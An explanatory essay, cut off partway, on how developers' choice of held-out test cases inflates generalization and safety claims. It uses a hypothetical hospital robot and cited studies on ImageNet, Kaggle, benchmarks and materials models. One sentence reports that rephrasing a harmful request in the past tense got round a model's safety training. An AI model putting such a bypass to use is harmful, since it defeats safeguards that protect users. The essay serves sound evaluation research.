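# How the choice of held-out tests inflates claims of safe generalization

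## Held-out tests and the claims that rest on them

A held-out test is the standard way to find out whether a machine-learning system has learned anything that carries over to new cases. Developers train the system on one set of data and measure how well it does on another set it has never seen. They then use the score to estimate how well the system will perform in use. The accuracy of that estimate depends on which cases are in the test, and the developers usually choose them. If their choice favours the system, even by accident, the reported score is higher than the score over all the situations they make claims about, and the difference is the inflation.

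Inflated claims are a nuisance in any field that ranks systems by score. They are more serious when they concern safe generalization, meaning that a system will keep behaving acceptably in conditions its training did not include.

### Splitting the data

A split is the rule that divides the available data into training, validation and test data. The model learns from the training data. Developers use the validation data to make choices such as how long to train or which of several versions to keep. They should use the test data, or held-out set, only after making those choices, because a developer who keeps whichever version scores best on the test has in effect trained on it.

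In a random split, a program shuffles the data and sets aside a fraction for testing, often a tenth or a fifth. In a standard split, the dataset's publisher divides the data once, and everyone afterwards trains and tests on the same parts. This makes results comparable between laboratories, but researchers across a whole field may slowly tune their models to one test.

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. A random split gives an in-distribution test. These two labels are coarse. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural-network researcher, illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. Photographs of the training forks from held-out angles are in-distribution. A new fork of similar design is technically out-of-distribution, but barely.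 A two-pronged wooden fork, seen from below through a transparent table against the light, is far out-of-distribution. The author thinks most evaluations of AI systems resemble the new fork of similar design, whereas the worry about alignment (whether a system's goals and conduct match what people want) concerns cases more like the wooden one.

Much robot training happens in simulators. Domain randomization means randomly varying the simulator's settings during training so that the policy, the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into actions, cannot rely on any one setting. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) separates visual randomization, which changes things like lighting and textures, from dynamics randomization, which changes physical properties such as mass and friction.

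### From a score to a claim

A generalization claim has the form "performance S holds over target population P", where P is the full range of situations the claim is about. A held-out test measures performance on the test cases, and extending that result to P requires an argument.

The simplest such argument is statistical, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set it out step by step. Take a model f and n test cases, each an input x with a correct answer y. A loss function ℓ gives the size of the error on each case, and the test measures the average:

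R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Researchers want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average loss over endless further cases from the same distribution. The test error R̂ is a good estimate of R if the test cases are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough, though weaker conditions sometimes suffice. But nobody can check directly that the cases were drawn this way, and the estimate holds only for the distribution they came from.

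As a test grows, the law of large numbers implies that its average converges to the average over the distribution that supplied the test cases. If P is some other population, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate for the wrong population. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat extrapolation to other distributions as a separate inference, which needs its own evidence that performance stays stable when the data change.

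A tester can also support the claim without typical cases, by showing that the test cases are at least as hard as anything in P. A score of S on them then means a score of at least S everywhere in P. So a test supports a claim about P when its cases either represent P or are at least as hard as anything in it, and convenience alone doesn't establish either.

Benchmark makers often choose test questions for convenience. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks. Another 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets, and a further 27.0% relied on them in part. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict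 performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

### One robot and three claims

Suppose a company builds a delivery robot for hospitals. Its engineers choose four dry floors to test it on: the office carpet, the workshop concrete, a tiled corridor and a wooden hallway. The robot completes 98 of 100 deliveries. The company could base three different claims on this result.

The most modest claim is "It works on these floors." P consists of the four floors, and the test covers all of them, so the only uncertainty comes from chance variation between runs.

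The claim "It works on floors like these" treats the four floors as a sample of dry carpet, concrete, tile and wood floors in general. The hundred runs are weaker evidence for this claim than they seem, because the engineers sampled only four floors. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for language models. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as performance over the wider universe of similar questions. Margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy because they have to account for which questions happened to be included. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in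 generalized accuracy.

The claim a hospital cares about is "It works on any floor it will meet." P now includes freshly mopped vinyl, the metal lip of a lift, spilled juice, and an entrance ramp covered in melting snow. Extra runs on the four dry floors, however many, provide no evidence about any of these. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of the differences between simulators and the real world, lists changing surfaces, changing friction and debris among the disturbances that ground robots cannot predict.

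A little arithmetic shows how the gap behaves. Let w be the share of P that the test missed, S the score on the part it covered, and m the score on the missed part. The true average over P is (1 − w)S + wm, so the inflation is w(S − m). If 5% of the robot's journeys cross wet floors, and it completes only 20% of those, the true success rate is 94.1% against a reported 98%. An inflation of 3.9 points looks harmless. But the failure rate has gone from 2% to 5.9%, nearly three times the reported figure, and about two thirds of all failures now happen on wet floors, where a failure may mean sliding into a patient. (These numbers are invented; how large the inflation gets in real studies is the subject of the next section.)

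Engineers also have to choose the range of conditions in a simulated test. In *SimVLA* (2026), a project that trains mobile robots in simulated kitchens, the robot's static friction coefficient varies between 0.7 and 1.0 and its dynamic friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.0. Those values may be sensible for a kitchen, but a rubber wheel on soapy tile can have much less grip, and a held-out test that used the same ranges would never include such a floor, however many simulated kitchens it covered. Formal statistical methods for robot testing also depend on the choice of test conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) derives margins of error that need almost no assumptions about how the outcomes vary, but it takes as given a distribution of environments "in which we wish to evaluate" the robot and assumes that the test environments are random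 draws from it.

### Why safety claims depend more on the choice of test

Examples can show that a system is able to do something. If a model has written one working compiler, it can write a compiler, and it hardly matters who picked the task. But a claim that a system will not do something covers every case in P, including those nobody thought of. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes this as the difference between demonstrating presence and demonstrating absence. Separately, it says that mainstream AI research reports average performance, while safety research has to bound the worst case. A study can get one of these differences right and the other wrong, for instance by attacking a model in many ways and then reporting only the mean result.

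Reiter (2026) writes in *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers test text-generating systems, that a representative sample is enough to estimate average performance, but safety evaluation has to look for misbehaviour everywhere, including in edge cases. Reiter considers a medical system unacceptable if it gives good output 99.9% of the time and harmful output the other 0.1%.

Even a representative test can miss rare failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million representative prompts has about a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in actual use would contain about a hundred. Robot tests are far smaller, and Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Success* that tests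 of robot arms and grippers often stop at 10 to 60 trials. Even if a robot succeeds in all of 60 independent trials, its failure rate could still be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence. That bound also assumes that the floors or objects in the trials are a representative sample.

One response is to extrapolate from the test to inputs too rare to have appeared in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) scores each test input by how close the model came to failing, for example by the probability of a harmful answer, then fits a line to the highest scores and extends it to rarer inputs. This provides information about risk even when the model never failed in the test. But the method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and its forecast can be badly wrong when the test contains no examples of a rare kind of input, because the line describes only the inputs that were tested.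 Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts labeled "toxic", forecasting the highest probability that a response would open with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Failures also cluster, so one missed region can matter more than a good average. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on clinical questions without reference material. On each of the fifteen worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error. A test without those fifteen questions would have missed the most dangerous errors in the set, and its results would not have revealed the gap. A missed region can also be a simple change in grammar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites work in which putting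 a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training.

Capability claims can also fail because a test missed part of P, but safety claims fail more easily. Reiter describes a study of health advice in which language models did well when they received a written scenario or talked to a simulated patient, but much worse when they talked to real people, who often explain themselves in a confused way. If a model gives dangerous advice in even a few regions of P, the claim that it "does not give dangerous advice" is false, though it may still be true that it "usually gives sound advice". Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can establish safety for a general-purpose system, because the range of possible inputs is effectively unlimited. Researchers can, however, state plainly which part of P they tested.

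### The purpose decides the split

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation in language research, published from 1981 to 2024, and groups their complaints into 22 recurring concerns. Two of these are about how the split between training and test data determines which kind of generalization a test measures, and whether test cases should be random or deliberately hard. Random splits can give optimistic estimates and represent real use poorly, while hard cases expose weaknesses. Dhar and colleagues conclude that there is no one right answer and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

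Once the purpose of a test is fixed, many splits are wrong for it. If the robot's engineers want to know which of two wheel designs is better, testing both on the same four floors may be enough. To estimate how many deliveries will fail in an average week, they need a random sample of floors from the hospitals that will buy the robot. If they want to claim that it will not slide into anyone, they should look for the slipperiest floor in any of those hospitals and test it there. They could call any of these tests the right one only if they chose the purpose after seeing the results.

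Publication rules cover this only briefly. Dhar and colleagues checked the forms that authors fill in for the Association for Computational Linguistics and for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. On both forms, authors must give details of the split but need not explain why the test cases are random or hard. On the checklist that Dhar and colleagues propose instead, authors must explain how the division of the data supports "the intended generalization claim", which they cannot do without naming P.

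The main difference between a sound claim and an inflated one is that the sound claim names P. A narrow claim that is open about its limits is good science. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks every study to state the people, tasks and setting for which its findings should hold, and what further evidence would extend them. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example of narrowing a claim, using the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. When researchers rebuilt the test from scratch, models scored lower on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same. The evidence therefore gives decent support to the claim that one model is better at recognising images than another, but not to the claim that a model recognises images with a particular accuracy.

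A claim of generalization can mislead when it leaves out the population that was tested. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method on 1,000 "valid" grid layouts, sampled evenly from a space of layouts that the researchers defined. The method solves nearly all of them, which the researchers describe as "indicating strong generalization". The result supports that claim for valid layouts in that space, but the phrase doesn't include this limit. Restricting the test to "valid" layouts is also a choice about which cases count (a later section covers tests that leave out cases judged impossible).

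A limitations paragraph later in the paper does not fully correct this. In a small pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations in substance, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Ten papers and a single coder cannot establish how common this pattern is, but one would expect it if admitting a gap takes less work than testing it. The robot's makers could accurately print "98% on dry carpet, concrete, tile and wood" in their brochure. The claim "Handles hospital floors" would rest on the same hundred runs, and a buyer who saw only the 98% figure could not tell that all the floors tested were dry.

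## How the choice of test set changes the reported score

The hospital robot was tested only on dry floors, and its inflation (the reported score minus the score on the target population) was 3.9 points. Developers can inflate a score in three ways, which differ in what the developers know when they choose the test set.

Engineers can inflate a delivery robot's reported score in three ways, even if every delivery in the report really happened. They can choose tests beforehand that they think the robot will pass, for example by skipping a snowy entrance ramp because they expect it to slip there, without ever trying it. They can run the robot in many places and choose or drop tests after seeing the scores. Or they can keep the test fixed and adjust the robot until it does well, which is tuning on the test.

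### A worked example

Suppose the company could test its robot at any of several hundred hospitals, so that each hospital is a possible test set. The success rate varies from one hospital to the next along a normal curve with mean μ = 70% and standard deviation σ = 10 points. The target population is all the hospitals, so the true score is 70%. (These numbers are invented; the next section covers how much scores vary between real datasets.)

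If the engineers test at five random hospitals and report only the best result, they will report about 81.6% on average. This inflates the score by 11.6 points, because the best of five draws from a normal curve averages 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. The same arithmetic applies when someone scores many methods on one test and reports the best, which a later section covers.

Dropping the bad results is gentler. If the engineers discard every hospital with a score below a cutoff c, the average of the rest is

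μ + σφ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), with a = (c − μ)/σ

where φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the curve below a. With a cutoff of 60%, a is −1 and the average rises to 72.9%, at the price of discarding 16% of the hospitals. With a cutoff of 70%, the engineers discard half the hospitals and report 78.0%.

Choosing the test site beforehand can inflate the score nearly as much as choosing it afterwards. An auditor would find no hidden failures in the company's files, because nobody discarded a result. Suppose the engineers study photographs of five hospitals, guess how well the robot will do at each, and test only at the one where they expect the highest score. If their guesses correlate with the real scores at r, the expected result is μ + 1.163rσ. With r = 0.5, a fairly modest ability to guess, that gives 75.8%.

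The usual margin of error covers the luck of individual deliveries at one hospital, but not variation between hospitals. With 1,000 deliveries and a success rate of 70%, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/1000), or about ±2.8 points. If the engineers report a hospital where the robot scored 81.6%, the interval runs from about 79.2% to 84.0% and excludes the true figure. Averaging five random hospitals instead would give a margin that applies to the claim, and variation between hospitals alone would make it nearly ±9 points, about three times as wide as the single-hospital margin.

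### Dropping and picking datasets in published research

Machine-learning papers often report an average over several datasets, and one hard dataset can change that average substantially. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) reviews 28 papers on methods for choosing which columns of a dataset a model should use. It recalculates the average accuracy of one 2024 method, originally 83.95% over eight datasets, after removing the hardest ones. The average rises to 87.61% without nci9, a nine-class cancer dataset, and to 92.61% without the three lowest-scoring datasets, a gain of nearly nine points with no change to the method.

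The method's inventors reported all eight datasets, so this example shows a selection they could have made but didn't. Only four of the 28 papers used nci9, however, and a reader cannot tell whether the other 24 left it out because it is hard. The new methods beat all their rivals on every dataset in the papers from before 2010, which used 3.4 datasets on average, but on only 68.5% of datasets in the papers from the 2020s, which used 11 on average. Selective choice of datasets could explain this drop, but so could weaker rivals in the early papers, as Ebiele and colleagues themselves suggest.

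The choice of datasets can change which method looks best, as well as how good it looks. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then searched for the groups of datasets that made each method look best. With groups of four, a typical number in that field, they could present six of the 13 methods as the best and ten as among the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

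In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), the maintainers of a popular collection of datasets give an extreme example of this. They invented a deliberately worthless method and picked twenty datasets on which it beat a standard baseline every time. An outsider who saw only those twenty results would have thought the method was a good idea. They add that an outsider can almost never find out whether researchers picked their datasets before or after computing the results.

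Researchers can also select test cases within a single dataset. *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* describes a published study of a system that classifies polyps in medical video. According to this critique, the researchers removed the cases on which the system had low confidence, then removed the videos on which it performed poorly. Their score therefore covers only the videos the system could handle, and a doctor can't identify those in advance.

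### The garden of forking paths

This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. Anyone who analyses a study has to decide which cases to exclude, which measure to use and which groups to compare. Researchers call these choices "researcher degrees of freedom". Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that such choices can produce false findings even when a researcher chooses the hypothesis in advance and runs only one analysis.

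They distinguish four ways to run a statistical test. Here y stands for the data, T for the test and φ for the analyst's choices, including the rules for excluding data.

- The analyst has only one possible test and computes T(y).
- The analyst fixes φ before seeing the data and computes T(y; φ).
- The analyst looks at the data, makes choices that seem reasonable for those data, and computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)). Different data would have led to different choices.
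- The analyst "fishes", computing T(y; φ) for many versions of φ and reporting the best.

Gelman and Loken think researchers mostly let the data guide their choices and seldom fish for results. When critics complain about undisclosed choices, researchers hear an accusation of fishing and truthfully reply that they ran only one analysis. But running only one analysis doesn't by itself make a p-value valid, because the p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data.

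One of Gelman and Loken's examples resembles dropping a test set. A team of psychologists had predicted a link between men's upper-body strength, their social status and their views on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the predicted effect was not statistically significant on the questionnaire the team used in Denmark. The team noticed that two of the questions were unreliable among Americans and removed them, after which the effect became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that this decision may make perfect sense, but they object that it depended on the data.

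Small, defensible exclusions can add up in the hospital robot example. Suppose the engineers investigate every hospital where the robot scored below 60%, and at half of them they find a good reason to discard the result: a lift was out of order, or a contractor had left cables across a corridor. The remaining hospitals average 71.3%, a modest inflation of 1.3 points, and each exclusion would satisfy a reviewer. The score is inflated because nobody looked for broken lifts at the hospitals where the robot did well. The engineers could avoid this by excluding every hospital with a broken lift, whatever its score, and then claiming success only for hospitals with working lifts.

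*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) compares 13 prediction methods on 18 datasets under many combinations of reasonable choices. The ranking of the methods depended mainly on the datasets and the performance measure, and less on how the analysts filled in missing values or combined results across datasets.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

The best-known measurement of how much a selection rule can change a score came from researchers studying a different question. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. Models assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" or "throne". By 2018, researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for most of a decade, and many suspected that this had inflated the scores.

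In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, and kept to uploads from about the same period. They then showed grids of 48 images to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to select every image that contained an object of a given class. At least ten workers saw each image. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly the image shows its object.

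The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both the new and the original images. For each class, they drew ten new images with the same distribution of selection frequencies as the originals, and they removed wrongly labelled images by hand. Every model they tested was less accurate on the resulting 10,000 images than on the original test images, by 11.8 percentage points on average. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

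Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, D and D′ the distributions that supplied them, and L a model's error rate on each:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracketed term is the adaptivity gap, the effect of tuning on the old test images. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of drawing the new images from a slightly different source. The third is random sampling error, which should not exceed about one point with 10,000 images.

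The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than older models did, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most years of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause, though they could not rule out that tuning had lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

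They then drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, changing only the rule for choosing ten images per class.

| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the original images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Sample from images that at least 70% of workers selected | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
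| Take the images that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, and a researcher could have published any of them as a new ImageNet test. Yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the last. This gap is as wide as the range of accuracies across nearly all the neural networks in the study, which covered more than five years of progress.

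### The reply

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching rule had made the new test harder than the old one. Each image's selection frequency came from about ten workers, so it was a noisy measurement. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images for clarity, while the Flickr candidates were unfiltered and included many poor images. So when an original image and a Flickr candidate both had a measured frequency of 75%, the candidate was more likely to be a worse image whose measurement was too high by chance.

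Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of trick coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that happened to land heads every time. The two piles now have identical records, so studying those ten flips further can't reveal the difference, but ten more flips would.

They measured the selection frequencies again by showing each image to 40 new workers. The original images averaged 85.2%, while the new images that were supposed to match them averaged 80.7%. They also repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' raw data, using five workers per image instead of ten. Using fewer workers adds noise, which should increase the bias, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

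After a statistical correction for this bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Tuning and differences between individual workers might each account for some of the remainder. The correction also changed how the old and new scores were related, so that each point gained on the old test went with 1.01 points (±0.09) on the new one. Newer models therefore no longer appear to lose less than older ones, but they don't lose more either, so there is still no sign that years of tuning produced gains on the old test that don't carry over to the new one.

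The reply shows that the models were not responsible for much of the low score, but it also strengthens the case that test selection affects results. Careful researchers designed a selection rule to be neutral, checked that it had worked, and still moved the score by about eight points without noticing. They had no stake in a low score, whereas developers who choose their own tests usually have a stake in a high one.

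### Reusing one fixed test

Theory also gives good reason to worry about tuning on a test. As *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains, a test of ten thousand cases can score a batch of models with little error if they were all designed without looking at the test. The error can be much larger when each model's score guides the design of the next. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, describe the worst case for yes-or-no predictions. After k rounds of feedback on a test with n cases, an attacker can build a model whose score exceeds its true accuracy by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 1,000 rounds and 10,000 cases, √(k/n) is about 0.32, which suggests the score could be inflated by tens of percentage points.

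Ordinary practice comes nowhere near this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants compete to build the most accurate model. Kaggle divides each competition's test data into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and can tune their models against it. Kaggle reveals the private scores only at the end. If tuning inflates scores, the public scores should be higher than the private ones.

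Tuning to the public test set mostly did not inflate scores in the competitions the researchers studied. They looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with more than 35,000. In most of them, public and private scores differed by less than two points on average, and the public score was higher about as often as the private one. Among the top tenth of submissions, where tuning should matter most, the researchers found some signs of inflation, but the effect was typically less than one point.

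Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. Four of these had very little test data. In three, the public or private part of the test set had roughly 100 to 200 cases, and the fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The largest gap, in a competition to detect which surface a robot is on, came from the way the data was split rather than from overfitting. The organisers confirmed that the split was not purely random.

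Researchers have proposed several reasons why tuning did so little harm. Recht and colleagues point out that people only submit models that already do well on the training data, a far narrower set than all the models an attacker could construct. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes part of the effect to the models being alike, since a thousand similar models leave much less room for lucky picks than a thousand unrelated ones. Feldman and colleagues show that the worst case is milder when a model has to choose among many classes. But *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds that over-tuning does some harm in a sizeable minority of automated searches for the best training settings, though none in about 60% of them.

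Thousands of attempts on one fixed test typically shifted the score by less than a point, whereas a change in the rule for choosing images lowered it by up to 14. These figures come from different tasks, so their ratio means little, but the difference in scale is hard to dismiss. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that shifts in the data may be a more pressing problem than reuse of the test. A developer's promise to have looked at the test data only once addresses what is usually the smaller risk. How the test cases were chosen matters more, but papers tend to give it less space.

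Kaggle's organisers also fixed the test, so contestants could not choose it and nobody could drop a case after a bad result. Because the public and private parts came from the same pool, the agreement between their scores shows only that the public score was accurate for that pool. The result also doesn't apply to small tests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum, while many robot tests use 60 trials or fewer.

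### When developers know the tasks in advance

A fixed test can still mislead if developers know what it covers and train accordingly. A company that knows a leaderboard includes algebra and English reading can train its model hard on both. Unlike a model that has only memorized leaked test questions, this model really is better at both skills and would do well on fresh questions too. But the company has less reason to work on anything the leaderboard leaves out, such as safety in other languages. In the earlier formula for inflation, w(S − m), this training raises S, the score on the tested part, and leaves m, the score on the missed part, unchanged.

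*Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The set F contains all the tasks that matter to society, and each task f has a weight μ(f) for how much it matters. A model θ is worth its weighted average performance over all the tasks, Σ μ(f)f(θ). The evaluator knows only some of these tasks. It announces how it will score models, the developer trains the model that will score best, and society gets whatever that model is worth.

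Their first theorem concerns an evaluator that publishes a fixed list of tasks and doesn't know all of F. Whatever scoring formula the evaluator uses, there are situations in which the developer's best choice is worse for society than another model it could have trained. To prove this, they add an unlisted task that matters a great deal and on which a different model does best. The developer has no reason to train that model. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or how large the loss is. The loss could be small if the skills needed for the listed tasks also help with everything else.

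As a remedy, they propose that the evaluator keep its tasks private and score each model on one drawn at random. The developer then has to train for every task that might appear, including some the evaluator has never heard of, because the developer doesn't know which tasks the evaluator knows. If the developer's beliefs about the test match the true weights μ, the best model for the developer is also the best for society. If they don't match, the loss is at most 4B × TV, where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task and TV is the share of probability that must move to turn the developer's beliefs into μ. Since no loss can exceed B, this bound is uninformative once TV reaches a quarter.

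Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because the developer learns from every round which tasks tend to appear. A single random task gives a very noisy score, so a practical evaluator would use k tasks in each round. After t rounds the developer has seen kt tasks, and the limit on society's loss has risen to 4B × kt/(kt + |F|), where |F| is the number of tasks in F. With 400 tasks in F and eight per round, the limit exceeds B after about 17 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. The evaluator can counter this by continually finding gaps in its coverage, for instance from users' reports of failures, and adding tasks to fill them.

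Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation, using the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. They built 400 tasks that drew on eight underlying skills, but the evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that used four of those skills. When the evaluator published fixed tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, and publishing more of the 90 didn't help. With random private tasks, a developer who knew of all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible model. Over repeated rounds, society's loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its coverage, but rose and then fell if it did. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated rarely, which they note is how many benchmarks operate by default.

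The simulated developer could redirect its training at will, while real companies adapt more slowly and may have other reasons to build broadly capable models. Putting new tasks to use may also be harder than finding them. HELM, a well-known public benchmark suite, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year. A private test requires more trust from the public, since outsiders who cannot see the tasks cannot check how the evaluator chose them.

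## Test data that is close to the training data

Even when developers fix a test in advance and keep it private, it may be too easy because its cases closely resemble the training data. Papers often label test cases "unseen", "zero-shot" or "out-of-distribution". These labels are usually accurate, because the exact cases or their category were missing from the training data, but they don't show how similar each case is to the nearest training example.

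A system can handle cases near its training data by interpolation, or filling the gaps between training examples. Extrapolation, or predicting beyond those examples, is usually harder. If the target population P contains distant cases and the test contains only near ones, the distant cases are the missed part of P, and the inflation is again w(S − m).

### Image corruptions

ImageNet-C is a standard test of how well image classifiers cope with poor image quality. It contains ImageNet's test photographs damaged in 15 ways, such as motion blur, fog and random noise, each at five strengths. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures.

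Developers can improve their scores with data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images, for instance by shifting them or changing their colours, so that the model learns to ignore such changes. Training on the test corruptions would defeat the purpose of the test, so researchers leave those exact corruptions out of their augmentations and treat them as unseen.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution isn't enough. In a small experiment, they trained several classifiers, each with one type of augmentation, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the augmentations included. Geometric augmentations clearly reduced the error, while colour augmentations did not help. This is because the training procedure overlays altered copies of each image, and a few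 shifted copies of a photograph laid over each other look much like a blurred photograph.

To measure this kind of similarity, they used a separately trained network that turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. Any transform t, whether an augmentation or a corruption, gets a position in feature space from the average change it makes:

f(t) = average over images x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

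Here f̂(x) stands for the features of image x. The minimal sample distance (MSD) between an augmentation scheme and a corruption runs from the corruption's average position to the nearest of 100,000 augmentations sampled from the scheme:

MSD = min over sampled a of ‖f(a) − average over c of f(c)‖

They used the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. So a few augmentations that resemble a corruption can make the test easy, even if the augmentation scheme differs greatly from that corruption on average.

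Mintun and colleagues then trained models with 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine common transforms. Models generally made fewer errors on a corruption when their augmentation scheme was closer to it, though brightness was an exception. The rank correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

If closeness explains the good scores, scores should drop on corruptions unlike the 15 in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that a model trained with only default augmentation would make about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. They fixed this procedure before seeing the augmentation methods' scores, so they could not pick corruptions to defeat a particular method.

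| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set | Improvement over default, old set | Improvement over default, dissimilar set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

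AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good on ImageNet-C. But Patch Gaussian adds patches of random noise to the training images, and several ImageNet-C corruptions are kinds of noise. On the dissimilar set, Patch Gaussian loses seven eighths of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. All seven methods in the study did worse on the dissimilar set, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Five other robust models, which don't rely mainly on augmentation, showed no consistent change, so the dissimilar set does not seem to be harder in general.

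The dissimilar set has only ten corruptions, and leaving out two of them would nearly eliminate the improvement from AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian. Their errors would be 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for default augmentation. One of those two corruptions is also conceptually similar to impulse noise, although it is far away by the distance measure. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out dissimilar corruptions for a final test, just as researchers already hold out images.

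### New materials

Materials scientists use machine learning to predict the properties of compounds. To test whether a model generalizes to new chemistry, they often hold out a whole category from training, such as every compound that contains magnesium, and test on it. This sounds like a much harder test than a random split.

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests of this kind. Each test held out the materials that contained a particular element, contained elements from a particular row or column of the periodic table, or had a particular type of crystal symmetry. The models had to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The main measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average,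 and negative for worse ones.

Most of the tests turned out to be easy. When Li and colleagues left out one element at a time from a database of 146,000 materials, a neural network called ALIGNN reached an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so in 68%. The clear failures mostly involved a few nonmetals, particularly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

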